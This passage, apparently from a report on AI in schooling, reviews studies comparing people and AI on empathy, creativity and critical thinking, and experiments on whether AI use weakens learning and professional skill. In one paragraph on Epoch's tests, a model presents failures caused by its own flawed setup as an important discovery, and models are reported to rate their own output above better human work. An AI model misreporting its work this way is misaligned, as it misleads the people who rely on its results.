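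Viberg and colleagues write that people need motivation as well as competence, since someone who knows how to question an output may still accept it passively. They cite a study of teachers' professional learning in which more control over the AI helped mainly those who already wanted to improve. But even a motivated new teacher can be too afraid of her head of department to question an output. UNESCO wants teachers to become "critical reviewers of AI", in Miao's words, and the Teacher Task Force's *Promoting and protecting teacher agency in the age of artificial intelligence* defends their dignity and professional autonomy. Autonomy is probably the better answer to the new teacher's problem, because it depends on the employer as well as on the teacher's character.

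An employer can make disagreement easier or harder without intending to. If staff must give written reasons only when they overrule an AI, as Lopes and colleagues proposed, agreeing becomes the quickest way to finish. Employers would avoid this by asking for a sentence of explanation in a random sample of all decisions, whether or not the reviewer agreed with the AI.

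## Tests that compare people and AI on these competences

If a school reserves work for people because they are better at it, it needs evidence that they still are. Researchers have compared people with AI on empathy, creativity and critical thinking, usually by giving both the same task and having judges rate the results. These tests can show who writes the kinder reply or finds the flaw in a study, but not whether software feels or understands anything. Most of them use short written tasks between strangers, which are a small part of a teacher's work.

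The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, introduced in 2025, give the broadest overview. They rate AI on nine scales of five levels, with full human equivalence at the top. They put AI at level 3 for creativity and at level 2 for both social interaction and "metacognition and critical thinking", where metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking. Empathy has no scale of its own. The ratings are expert judgements of the systems available in late 2024, and they are already out of date because several generations of models have appeared since.

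### Empathy in written replies

To measure empathy, researchers usually show raters a message from someone in difficulty, with replies from people and from AI, and ask how empathic each reply seems. AI replies have scored higher in most of these comparisons. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), human replies averaged 3.71 and replies from three language models averaged 4.14 to 4.20. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 19 such results by Ong and colleagues, in which AI replies scored 0.54 standard deviations higher on average. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread, a random AI reply would be rated above a random human one about 65% of the time.

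The human writers in such studies are often ordinary people recruited online, but AI has also outscored trained ones. Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues found in 2025 that outside raters judged GPT-4's replies more compassionate than those of experienced crisis-line workers. The models in these studies are all old now, and current ones probably write at least as well.

Rating a single reply doesn't measure how people react to many replies over time. As its title indicates, *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* found that AI replies tend to follow a template. A student may find one such reply warm, but after the tenth with the same structure, she may stop believing it.

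Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, separated the parts of empathy. In their first experiment, 641 people rated short pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half by people and half by GPT-4. Some raters read that people had written all the advice, some that AI had, and some got no information. The ratings ran from 1 to 5:

| What raters judged | Human text, labelled human | Human text, labelled AI | AI text, labelled human | AI text, labelled AI |
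| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall quality | 3.64 | 3.52 | 4.13 | 3.91 |
| Author detects the friend's feelings | 3.58 | 3.54 | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| Author wants to engage with the friend | 3.96 | 3.86 | 4.32 | 4.13 |
| Author seems to have felt something similar | 3.46 | 3.31 | 3.34 | 3.23 |

The AI's advice did significantly better on the first three measures, however it was labelled. On the last measure, which is closest to sharing someone's feelings, people's advice did slightly better, but the difference was not significant.

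GPT-4 had instructions to sound human, though, and Festor and colleagues used the 50 AI texts that earlier readers had found most human, so these were not typical chatbot output. The researchers chose the human texts in the same way. The experiment therefore shows what AI can write when asked to sound like a person, which is also what a student would get from a teacher who used it to write in her own name.

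### The same reply with an AI label

Festor and colleagues expected the AI label to lower several of the ratings. All eight averages in the table fell, by 0.04 to 0.22 points, but no fall met their strict test of significance. AI advice labelled as AI still scored higher for quality than human advice labelled as human. They excluded 288 people who misremembered their instructions, which left 268 people in the AI-label group, 218 in the human-label group and 155 in the group with no label. Because the losses were uneven, the groups may no longer be strictly comparable.

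Two earlier experiments, which Festor and colleagues summarise, found a clearer effect. Yin and colleagues (2024) replied to people who had described an upsetting situation. Replies from Microsoft's Bing Chat made people feel more heard than human replies did, but only if they thought a person had written them. Rubin and colleagues (2025) also had people share an emotional experience, and the same reply seemed less empathic to those who believed it came from AI. The AI label mainly reduced people's sense that the author shared their feelings and cared about them. People were willing to wait much longer for a human reply even when they could have an AI one immediately.

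The people in these two experiments read about their own troubles, whereas Festor's raters judged advice for an imagined friend. People may judge advice for someone else mostly by its words, but when the trouble is their own, they may also care who took the time to write to them. No experiment here tested that explanation directly, but if it is right, the studies with the larger label effects are the better guide for schools, because students who ask for help are usually asking about their own troubles.

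Suppose a student writes to her tutor that she is falling behind because her father is ill. A chatbot could describe her situation accurately and suggest a sensible plan, perhaps better than the tutor would. If she only wants to put the problem into words, that may be enough. But if she wants to be understood, she wants a particular person to know about her father, remember it next week and perhaps move a deadline. A well-written reply doesn't provide that unless a person has read her message.

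A school also can't avoid the label effect by hiding the AI. The student would feel heard because she believed something false. If she found out, she would have reason to doubt the tutor's earlier messages too. The English teacher in Washington State who asked a chatbot for a paragraph "in teacher voice" took this risk. A tutor who reads the student's message, decides what to offer and then uses AI to improve the wording is in a much better position, because the tutor has actually paid attention to the student.

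### Creativity on idea-generation tests

Most creativity tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas from one starting point. In the Alternative Uses Task, people list unusual uses for an ordinary object such as a brick. In the Divergent Association Task, they name ten words that are as unrelated as possible, and software scores how far apart their meanings are. The second test is easy to run on a large scale, but it measures only novelty, so a program that picked ten random nouns from a dictionary would do well on it.

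AI used to match or beat the average person on these tests but lose to the best people. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found this when they compared models of the GPT-4 generation with 100,000 people on the ten-word test. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) found the same pattern with a word-association test. Leading models matched a representative sample of American adults, but professional actors did better than either. People's scores ranged from 0.346 to 0.850, and the models' scores ranged from 0.689 to 0.825.

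The lowest scores of people and AI differed much more than their highest scores. AI's main advantage on this test was that it never did badly, while some people did very badly, perhaps because they were bored. The top human score also depends on how many people take part, since a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional.

An AI can score above the human average on a test while many people still do better. If it scored half a standard deviation above the average, it would beat about 69% of people, and about nine pupils in a class of 30 would do better than it. If it scored 1.5 standard deviations above the average, only about two would.

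That larger figure comes from *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), which compared teams of AI models with teams of people on six practical problems that required ideas to be both new and useful. The AI teams scored 0.297 on average and the human teams 0.151, a difference of 1.50 standard deviations. Unlike in the earlier tests, the AI teams also led at the top of the range. This is the strongest recent evidence against a general human advantage in creativity.

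But human teams are a fairly weak comparison. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that people who brainstorm together usually produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone, partly because they have to take turns. Shyness and forgetting ideas while waiting to speak can also limit human teams, but not AI models. The AI would have had more difficulty outperforming people who worked separately and then pooled their ideas.

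*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) lists conflicting comparisons, some won by people and some by machines, and attributes much of the disagreement to method. Several studies had few human participants or few AI answers, and people's motivation varied. Someone paid a small fee to list uses for a brick has little reason to continue after the obvious ones.

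Professionals with a paying client have more reason to try than people taking a word test. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test on real freelance projects, including graphic design, architecture and video. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. In July 2026 they judged the best model's work to be at least as good in about 16% of projects. The test measures more than creativity, since an AI with a good idea for a logo can still fail by delivering a broken file. Even so, satisfying a client is much harder for AI than beating most people on a word test.

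### Better ideas that resemble one another

A test that scores each idea separately doesn't measure how similar the ideas are to one another. In a 2024 study, Doshi and Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with the option of getting ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative on average, and the less creative writers gained most. But the AI-assisted stories were also more similar to one another than the stories people wrote unaided.

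A little statistics shows how a class can lose even though each pupil gains. If ideas vary in quality with average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the best of *n* independent ideas is on average worth

*μ* + *σ* × *m*(*n*),

where *m*(*n*) grows with the number of ideas. It is about 0.85 for three ideas and 2.04 for 30. Take a hypothetical class of 30 pupils who think of their own project topics, with *μ* = 0 and *σ* = 1. Their best topic will be worth about 2.04. Now suppose they all ask the same chatbot, which raises the average to 0.5 but gives such similar suggestions that the class has only three really different topics. The best is then worth about 0.5 + 0.85 = 1.35. The average topic has improved and the best one has got worse.

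Whether this happens depends on how similar the suggestions are, and pupils could reduce the problem by giving the chatbot different starting points. Dong and Yakura (2026) go further in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, arguing that models can neither imitate nor sustain the creativity a group gets from its members' differences. The "cannot" in the title may prove too strong, since developers could train models to vary more. For now, the evidence for a human advantage is stronger for variety across a group than for the creativity of an average person.

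Because teachers mark each essay separately, a teacher may give 30 similar essays high marks without noticing that the class's work has become less varied.

### Original research

The standard is harder in research, because an idea has to be new to everyone. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports on a project in which 936 AI agents worked for 12 weeks, mostly on questions about AI itself. People chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designed the studies and wrote them up. In a blind comparison with recent human papers, the agents' papers scored higher for rigour, clarity and not claiming too much, but the human papers scored higher for novelty and significance. About 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers.

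One paper in five is enough to refute the claim that AI can't be original. The gap is still large, but the agents tended to choose small models and minor variations on existing tests, so part of it may reflect their choice of projects rather than what they could have invented. Some of the novelty ratings also came from language models, which rate novelty imperfectly.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, set AI agents a narrower task, which was to invent a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments. The test covers a single invention, and it compares the agents with the best human performance, since most human researchers would not have come up with the technique either.

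### Finding flaws in other people's work

Critical thinking is hard to test. Many reasoning benchmarks (standard sets of questions for AI) no longer distinguish the leading models, which all score near the top. The questions are also guaranteed to have an answer and to include the facts needed to reach it. A teacher reading an essay has no such guarantee, and must notice a problem before she can reason about it.

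Tests with planted errors come closer to this. In a 2008 study, 607 reviewers for a medical journal read papers about clinical trials that contained deliberate flaws, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients at random. The reviewers found 27% of the flaws. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that a team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California gave the same task to 15 language models. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the flaws, and the weakest model found more than half. In another check on 58 trials published in 2026, the detection rate was 99%.

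The comparison somewhat favours the AI. Nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every flaw, and many probably stopped after finding one serious enough to reject the paper. The models also had guidance on trials that was published after 2008, and some may have been trained on the old papers, although the 2026 trials make that a less likely explanation. Even so, it would be hard to argue that people are better at finding known kinds of flaw in a technical paper.

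The 96% is a value of *c* in the first section's notation. A low *w* matters too, because a model that flagged every sentence would catch every error but also flag all the sound work. A school that wanted to use AI to check essays for weak arguments would need to know both numbers.

### Judging quality and importance

Judging how good a piece of work is, or which of its findings matter, takes a different skill. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) compared AI and human creativity ratings of 1,103 ideas and found a moderate correlation. Models that applied a broader range of standards were better at separating the ideas people found creative from the rest. Moderate agreement is a poor basis for a student's grade, but it doesn't show that the AI was wrong, because people often disagree about creativity too.

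Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested AI models' judgement on tasks like those its own staff do. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff then marked the results against the standard they apply to colleagues. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two models met 65% of the criteria. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgement.

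For example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. A teacher would make the same mistake if she set an hour's worth of questions in a 20-minute test and concluded that a fifth of the class didn't know any physics. Every step of her analysis might be correct, but she would have failed to ask whether her own test caused the result.

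The newer models in the November round had similar problems. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

That last result is worrying for schools. If a model rates its own writing above better work, it may also overrate essays that students wrote with its help, and students who worked alone would lose marks by comparison. This is only a possibility, because Epoch did not test essay marking. An exam board could check it cheaply by having the model mark a mix of AI-written scripts and human ones of known quality.

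Epoch's results probably overstate the general human advantage. Epoch compared AI with skilled staff who know what is expected in their organisation, and the average person would presumably fail most of these tasks too. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and excluding the tasks AI does well leaves the ones it fails.

People's advantage is also shrinking quickly. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, which is 17 points higher than the leading models scored in October. The two rounds may not be strictly comparable, but a gap that can narrow this much in a month is a poor basis for a ten-year curriculum.

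Other tests show the same weakness. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes 91 tasks from multi-week projects built from thousands of files, such as emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. The stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. The 3% figure doesn't show how AI compares with people, who would also overlook things in thousands of files. But teachers combine sources in this way when they connect a weak essay with a missed lesson and a remark in the corridor.

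### Which human advantages survive

AI can write an empathic reply, at least when strangers judge a single message. But many people still value a reply more when it comes from someone who has actually paid attention to them. Improving AI's writing won't remove this advantage, because it doesn't depend on how well the reply is written. A guideline would therefore do better to require teachers to give students personal attention than to claim that machines lack empathy.

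The average person no longer has a clear advantage over AI in generating ideas. The best people had one in tests up to 2025, and professionals still do better than AI on most real projects, but the result for AI teams suggests that the best people could lose their advantage too. The variety of ideas from a group of people working independently has held up better, and schools can protect it fairly easily by having pupils write down their own ideas before anyone opens a chatbot.

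In critical thinking, people no longer have an advantage over AI in finding known kinds of error. In November 2026, skilled people were still better at deciding what matters and at doubting their own results. This is weak evidence that an ordinary reviewer would be better, since the Greek teachers in Goulas and colleagues' experiment left much of an obvious marking error uncorrected. The human advantage is also greater in some school tasks than in others. Checking an essay against a detailed marking scheme is close to finding planted flaws, while deciding what the scheme should reward, or which of a pupil's 14 mistakes to mention, is closer to the work the models did badly at Epoch.

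None of these comparisons includes a teacher who has taught the same pupil for a year. She may write a clumsier reply than a chatbot but still be right that "I'm fine" means the opposite, because she knows how the pupil usually talks. This advantage comes from knowing the pupil rather than from general empathy, so a teacher who sees 200 pupils for an hour a week each may not have it.

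## Experiments on whether using AI weakens these competences

People could get worse at the things they now do better than software if software does the work that exercises those abilities. Deskilling can mean losing an ability or never acquiring it. A teacher who has marked history essays for 20 years might judge them less surely after three years of approving a computer's marks. A new teacher who starts with the software might never learn to judge them, and nobody would see a decline because she has no earlier record to compare with.

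People learn most skills by attempting the task and correcting their mistakes. A pupil factorising a quadratic has to recall the method, try a pair of numbers, see that it fails and try another. If a chatbot gives her the factors, she hands in a correct answer without doing any of that. But handing over part of a task can help her learn. If software does the arithmetic while she decides which equation to set up, she gets more practice at the harder part.

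### Scores with AI and scores without it

If AI helped a pupil with her homework, her score shows little about what she has learned. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) separate performance, or how well a pupil does at the time, from learning, a lasting change in what she can do on her own. They criticise a pooled analysis of 69 studies in which AI raised students' "academic performance" by 0.7 standard deviations, because much of that gain probably came from tasks the AI helped with.

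The gain looks much smaller when students take the test without AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) pooled 14 randomised experiments that compared students who had used AI with students who had not, and tested both groups without it. The average gain was 0.19 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). In one of these experiments, 69 young people learned to program, some with an AI that wrote code. The AI raised scores by 1.67 standard deviations among those who had it while they were using it, but made no detectable difference on a test without it straight afterwards.

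### The mathematics trial in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. About 50 classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some classes practised with "GPT Base", which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used "GPT Tutor", which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The rest had only their textbooks and other usual resources, according to Knowledge at Wharton. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

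| | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The 17% difference amounts to about 5 marks out of 100, because pupils who had practised without AI averaged only about 31 on the exam. Contractor and Reyes convert the difference to 0.19 standard deviations. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used the plain chatbot as a "crutch" during practice and then did worse without it.

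GPT Tutor prevented nearly all of the harm but produced no gain. Its users did more than twice as well in practice as pupils without AI but about the same on the exam, so a teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought they were far ahead.

The trial covered a few topics over one term, so it shows that pupils learned less new material, not that they forgot maths they already knew. GPT-4 also made far more mistakes than current models, which would give pupils more right answers to copy, but copying would presumably teach them no more than it did in the trial.

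### Trials that found gains or no effect

Contractor and Reyes also ran their own experiment, in which students learned more with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Only some were allowed to use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, those students scored about 7 points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later they scored about 4 points higher than the others, who averaged 50%, but this difference was just short of statistical significance.

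Cheating may account for part of the first result. Students who had been allowed to use AI broke the test rules more often, and excluding everyone who admitted it cuts the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things. A few had it write for them, and their essays scored 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone when they wrote alone a week later. This fits the Turkish result, but the group had only about seven students, going by the paper's percentages.

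The other trials that Contractor and Reyes reviewed had mixed results:

| Trial | AI that learners used | Later score without AI, compared with no AI (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sierra Leone, school maths | Gemini's Guided Learning, in half of weekly lessons | +0.26 |
| Nigeria, school English | Chatbot, in sessions guided by teachers | +0.21 |
| Berlin, university economics | Tutor, available throughout | +0.34 |
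| Berlin, university economics | Tutor, only after ten minutes' reading | +0.13 (not significant) |
| Munich, programming | ChatGPT | −0.01 |
| Munich, programming | Tutor with safeguards | −0.07 |
| Nottingham, Esperanto | ChatGPT | +0.04 |
| Nottingham, Esperanto | ChatGPT with advice on using it to learn | −0.12 |

The two school trials are large and their results are encouraging, but in Sierra Leone Google's LearnLM team was testing Google's own product. The Nigerian sessions took place after school, so extra teaching time may explain some of the gain there. Several of the biggest gains in the pool of 14 studies come from medical and dental courses with fewer than 200 students.

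Other results are close to zero. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a trial in a course on mathematical proof, 75 students got AI help earlier than 78 others. Their homework scores were 2.6 points higher, but on the midterm exam, which everyone took without AI, they averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled ten studies of programming courses and found a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.47. In some of those studies, students could use AI in the test, so the figure reflects performance with AI as well as learning.

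### Homework over several years

Longer studies of ordinary schoolwork are more worrying. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) used 30 months of records on 26,811 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12. Pupils started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in scores between those who had started and those who had not. Using AI raised homework scores by 18% and cut homework time by 30%, but monthly exam scores fell by 20% within six months. Scores in the high-school and college entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%. The full loss took about two years to appear, so a one-term trial would have missed much of it.

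Nobody assigned these pupils to use AI, however. A pupil who is losing interest in school may start copying her homework and also do worse in exams for other reasons. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* reports a loss of about 5% among pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week and 30% among those who used it for five hours or more. This pattern would appear if AI harmed learning, but also if the least interested pupils used it most.

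Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, tried to avoid this problem with data from ALEKS, an online maths platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems solved by moving parts of a graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. There was no such fall in supervised tests, so the students had probably not just become quicker at word problems.

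They also seem to have learned less. In supervised tests, the odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which would lower a 60% chance of a right answer to about 53%. The interval for this fall is wide, from 2% to 44%, and the data don't show which students used AI. But when nobody was supervising, the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain without AI.

Study time may account for much of the difference between these results and the Middlebury experiment. Everyone at Middlebury had the same 35 minutes, and students with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching, whereas a pupil who finishes her homework early can stop. Contractor and Reyes note that the exam losses in China fell mainly on the pupils who finished fastest, while AI users who took as long as non-users scored the same as them. The slower AI users may have been more conscientious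 to begin with, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

Professionals can also learn less when they use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz than those without it, and did not finish significantly faster. Engineers who engaged with the AI's answers tended to learn more than those who delegated the work to it, but the engineers chose how to use it, so the difference may have other causes.

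### Critical thinking and reported effort

The evidence on critical thinking is weaker because much of it is self-reported. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with AI. Workers who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own skills reported more. Many said that AI had made thinking take less effort and had shifted their work from producing material to checking it.

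The survey by Lee and colleagues did not test whether people who put in less effort with AI also become less able. Someone who finds a report easier to summarise with AI may still summarise it well without AI. Lee and colleagues asked about signs of critical thinking, such as checking an output, because people find it hard to observe their own thoughts. The survey also can't show whether trusting AI makes people think less or whether people who think less about a task are more willing to trust AI with it.

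Brain recordings need the same caution. In 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people writing essays, and found the weakest connectivity between brain regions in those using ChatGPT. Some difference would be expected, since people who don't compose their own sentences are doing a different task. Only 18 returned for a session in which they swapped conditions, too few to establish a lasting loss of ability.

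Two experiments are more informative because they tested students afterwards. Fan and colleagues ran a trial with 117 participants, which is also described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. ChatGPT improved students' essays but had no detectable effect on what they learned or could apply elsewhere. Students with ChatGPT also monitored their own work less, which Fan and colleagues call "metacognitive laziness". At Middlebury, by contrast, students who had been allowed to use AI were 0.35 standard deviations better at using evidence in essays they wrote alone a week later.

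Using evidence well is part of critical thinking, but the later essay was on the same topic, so the students may simply have known more facts to cite. Neither experiment shows whether a year of using AI would make students worse at spotting weak arguments in a subject they have just started.

### Doctors working without their AI

Better data on experienced professionals come from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they search. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres in the three months before they introduced such a system and the three months after. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others, and the main comparison covered only examinations without it.

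Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards they did so in 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study had no comparison group that never used AI, so some other change between the two periods may explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, but these are rare, so the study could easily have missed a change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on how doctors perform without AI after getting used to it.

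A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
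| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. Three of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in that group.

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues think the loss may be temporary. If so, it would be closer to a lapse of attention than to a lost skill. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth may search less carefully on a day without boxes. She could still miss growths that day, but the problem should be easier to correct than a lost skill.

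AI may help beginners develop the skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later work than doctors who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so the result could easily reflect differences between the individual doctors.

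### Teachers' marking and planning

Direct evidence on whether using AI weakens teachers' own skills appears to be scarce, and the closest studies measure something else. A good test would have teachers mark a set of scripts unaided, give half the teachers marking software for a year, and then have everyone mark another set unaided.

In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave an AI tool to randomly chosen teachers in a chain of Turkish schools. The teachers used it mostly to prepare lessons and exercises. *Efficient ≠ Good*, by Kirschner, reports that the analysis covered 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils in 14 schools. Pupils whose teachers had the tool were 0.11 standard deviations less motivated. Average achievement didn't change, but it fell among pupils of weaker teachers.

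Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat the AI's material as a first draft while weaker ones use it as it is. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* points out that the researchers did not observe lessons or examine the material. Teachers without the tool could also use other AI. The trial gives good reason to worry about lessons that teachers plan with AI, but it doesn't show that the teachers had become worse at planning. They might have taught as well as before if they had lost the tool the next day.

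The nearest study on marking concerns students. In *Enhancing graduate students’ evaluative skills through AI-supported collaborative marking*, Wu, Goh and colleagues (2026) had graduate students assess research papers with an AI that drew on experts' criteria. They compared this with marking by students alone and by AI alone, using 121 papers that experts had also marked. The average error against the experts' marks fell from 3.26 to 1.22 when students and AI worked together. Senior students planned and checked more, while junior students relied more on trial and error.

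This is a large improvement in the marks, but the AI may have supplied much of it. The students would have to mark new papers without the AI to show that their own judgement had improved. Some of the gain might also disappear without the AI. Yan and colleagues describe a study in which AI improved the feedback that undergraduates gave one another, but the improvement shrank once the AI was gone.

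Ofqual's worry about losing marking expertise is therefore reasonable but untested. Yan's trainee teachers who judged first had a small advantage two weeks later, but this could be due to chance.

### Creativity and empathy

The 14 studies that Contractor and Reyes pooled covered medicine, programming, maths, physics, languages, economics and engineering. None tested creativity or empathy, so their average gain may not apply to either.

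One concern about creativity is that AI makes people's work more alike, as it did with Doshi and Hauser's short stories. The Middlebury essays did not become more alike. Their average similarity without AI was 0.788 out of a maximum of 1, and access to AI changed it by only 0.003. AI had no effect a week later either. But students who have all read the same introduction to carbon capture will write fairly similar essays anyway, so this was not a demanding test of originality.

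Harsh Kumar and colleagues tested creativity in 2025, in two experiments with 1,100 people. Participants did better on creative tasks while they had AI help, but those who never had it generally did better on the final tasks, which everyone did alone. The experiments were short, so they show an after-effect of using AI rather than the gradual loss of an ability.

It is especially easy to mistake more empathic messages for greater empathy in the people writing them. In 2023 Ashish Sharma and colleagues reported a trial with 300 volunteers who support people in distress online. AI suggestions made the volunteers' replies more empathic, but the researchers were rating replies written with the AI's help. A test of empathy as a skill would have to check whether a volunteer can tell what someone feels without software suggesting a reply.

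### Designs that preserve skill

The best evidence on design comes from experiments in which everyone had the same AI tool but some learners had to do more of the thinking. Contractor and Reyes found six, and four of them raised later scores without AI:

| What the learners had | Later score, compared with using the same AI freely (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- |
| Hints instead of answers (Turkey) | +0.18 |
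| A structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 |
| Written guidance on using AI | +0.22 |
| A requirement to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| A tutor with safeguards (Munich) | No detectable difference |
| Written guidance on using AI (Nottingham) | No gain |

These figures compare two ways of using AI, so a positive number doesn't mean learners did better than they would have without AI. In Turkey, pupils given hints did only about as well as they would have without AI. The 0.78 comes from a trial with 95 students in three groups, and a larger trial would probably find a smaller effect.

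Written advice has a mixed record, since students can ignore it. Withholding answers or requiring notes is harder to ignore, but the Munich tutor shows that safeguards don't guarantee more learning. Making students wait doesn't guarantee it either. In Berlin, students who had to read for ten minutes before using the AI gained less than those who had it throughout, though the difference may be due to chance. It may still be right for markers to judge work before seeing the AI's assessment, since learning is only a side benefit of doing so.

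A school could also control how long pupils work. In a lesson, a pupil who gets a chatbot's explanation in two minutes still has the rest of the hour to try the next problem herself. Homework gives her no similar reason to continue, so teachers might limit AI to supervised lessons and regularly check what pupils can do without it.

An exam board could adapt the Polish centres' days without AI as a simple precaution for the teachers who mark its exams. Each season, every marker would mark a small batch of scripts without AI, including some whose marks senior examiners have already settled. The board would then know whether its markers were getting worse before the software failed and it had to rely on them.
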